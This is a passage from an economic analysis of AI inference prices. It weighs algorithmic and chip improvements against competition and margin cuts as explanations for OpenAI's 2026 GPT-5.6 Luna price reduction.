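| of which algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition: all models ÷ open-weight | 1.15 | 2.5 |

The factor for algorithms is about 3 on both tests, but competition accounts for 9 per cent of the total log fall on GPQA Diamond and 37 per cent on AIME. The estimates are imprecise, and the 90 per cent interval for algorithms runs from 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and from 1.4 to 7.9 on AIME. When all open-weight models are included, not just the best-value ones, the factor for algorithms on GPQA Diamond is 0.85, which would mean that algorithms got worse.

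"Algorithms" here means whatever remains after adjusting for chips. It includes better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and small models trained on the outputs of large ones. It also includes fuller batches and any change in the hosts' margins, which may be thin but could still vary.

Some of the factor of 3 may be due to chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the amount of agent work the world's AI chips could do grew 4.6-fold while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore supported about 1.8 times as much inference as a year before (4.6 ÷ 2.6). The estimate relies on a new index of chips' inference performance. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that inference performance can improve much more than raw speed. For example, a chip with faster memory can serve more users even if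 its arithmetic is no faster.

If chips had improved in the same way during the years Gundlach and colleagues studied, the factor left for algorithms would fall from 3.2 to about 1.8. This estimate is rough because the periods differ and Li measured capacity, not cost. Newer chips may also cost more per unit of computing power.

Neither study covers costs during the price cuts of 2026. To adjust for chips, Gundlach and colleagues assume that computing gets cheaper every year, but the cost of renting it rose in 2026. Anyone repeating their calculation for that year would need to use actual rents and, because rents rose, would attribute a larger share of any fall in open-weight prices to algorithms.

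### A drop in closed models only

Open-weight prices can also help explain a sudden fall in prices. If a new technique makes tokens cheaper to produce, hosts of open-weight models should be able to adopt it, and competition should force them to lower their prices. If only closed models become cheaper, their developers may simply have accepted thinner margins. Gundlach and colleagues gave this explanation for the sudden drop they saw among closed models with middling scores on GPQA Diamond.

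The inference is reasonable but depends on how fast techniques spread. Gundlach and colleagues themselves estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months to a year. A closed developer could find a way to halve its costs and keep it secret for that long, and meanwhile its prices would look the same as after a margin cut. If open-weight prices haven't fallen to match, that is much stronger evidence of a margin cut a year later than in the same month.

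Hosts' prices can also be misleading, because a host might sell below cost to attract customers or serve a model at lower precision than its developer intended. Gundlach and colleagues always used the cheapest host's price, so their series would include such offers.

### What paid for the Luna cut

OpenAI attributes the July cuts to efficiency. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how engineers and GPT-5.6 Sol itself rewrote low-level GPU code, which lowered serving costs by 20 per cent. They also made token generation more than 15 per cent more efficient by improving the small "draft" model that proposes several tokens at a time for the main model to check in one pass.

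If the two savings are separate and both apply fully to Luna, its cost fell to 0.80 ÷ 1.15 = 70 per cent of the earlier level. On a log scale, this reduction accounts for 23 per cent of the price cut. The rest would have to come from savings without a published figure, or from a reduction in OpenAI's margin.

OpenAI says that better load balancing, which spreads requests more evenly across its chips, "dramatically reduced" its costs. This and other unquantified improvements would have had to lower Luna's cost another 3.5-fold to explain the rest of the price cut.

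The timing makes that hard to believe. OpenAI had announced Luna's original price on 26 June, and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that the cut came only three weeks after the model's introduction. At the rate costs have fallen for the best-value open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a fivefold drop takes almost 13 months. OpenAI also attributes its gains to years of compounding improvements, most of which should already have been in place when it set the launch price.

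The cuts also differed too much between models to be explained by a saving they all shared. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 per cent and Terra's by 20 per cent, but left Sol's unchanged. Yet all three models benefited from its work on serving, and OpenAI used Sol to find many of the savings. Competition explains the pattern better, because cheap Chinese open-weight models put the most pressure on OpenAI's cheapest models. Luna's blended price fell from $2.25 to 45 cents, while DeepSeek had sold its small V4 Flash model for 17.5 cents since April. If Luna costs roughly as much to run as V4 Flash, its launch price left a very wide margin. Outsiders do not know Luna's size, so they cannot check whether the running costs are similar.

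Amazon, which also sells access to the models, matched the cuts on the same day. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) describes Amazon's cuts as in line with OpenAI's. If Amazon serves the models with its own software, its costs are unlikely to have fallen by the same percentages on the same date. But it may use OpenAI's software, or its contract may tie its prices to OpenAI's, so the matching cuts are weak evidence about whether lower costs explain the lower prices.

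A good counterargument is that a company short of chips has little reason to attract more customers at a loss, and OpenAI says that demand is growing faster than its capacity. It also launched GPT-6 Luna at half the price or less only eight weeks later. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*, reports that OpenAI again credited better inference and caching. This evidence suggests that Luna was cheap to serve, but not that its serving cost fell suddenly in July.

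Suppose that tokens OpenAI sold for a dollar in June cost 15 cents to produce. With the stated savings, the cost falls to about 10 cents and the price to 20 cents, so the margin drops from 85 to 48 per cent. OpenAI would still earn money on every token, and both explanations would be partly true. Efficiency gave it room to cut the price, and competition probably determined when and by how much.

The evidence that lower costs explain prices is stronger for the new models released in September. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 takes less compute to serve than Opus 5 and that its price reflects this. A new design can bring such a saving in one step. But Anthropic announced the price on the same day that OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol, so competition may also have influenced it.

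The most useful evidence would be the number of Luna tokens OpenAI produced per GPU-hour in the weeks before and after 30 July. A fivefold rise would support the efficiency explanation, while a rise of less than 50% would fit the savings OpenAI has published. Benchmark runs from before and after that date could show whether the model had also changed, for instance through lower precision.

Profit margins by model and quarter would also help, as they did with Intel, but company accounts are too broad. Anthropic's operating profit was about 8.4 per cent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to 第一财经's report on its stock-market filing. That figure covers all of Anthropic's models together and includes research and training costs, and the quarter ended before the summer's price cuts began. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company will not go public in 2026, so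 its investors will not see a comparable filing that year.

Later prices could provide some evidence of whether the cuts came from lower costs or lower margins, without access to company records. If the savings came from techniques that others can copy, hosts of small open-weight models should match them within about a year. If a provider later reverses a price cut, the cut is more likely to have come out of its margin. OpenAI guaranteed the August discount on GPT-5.6 Sol only until 21 November and described it as promotional in its price list.
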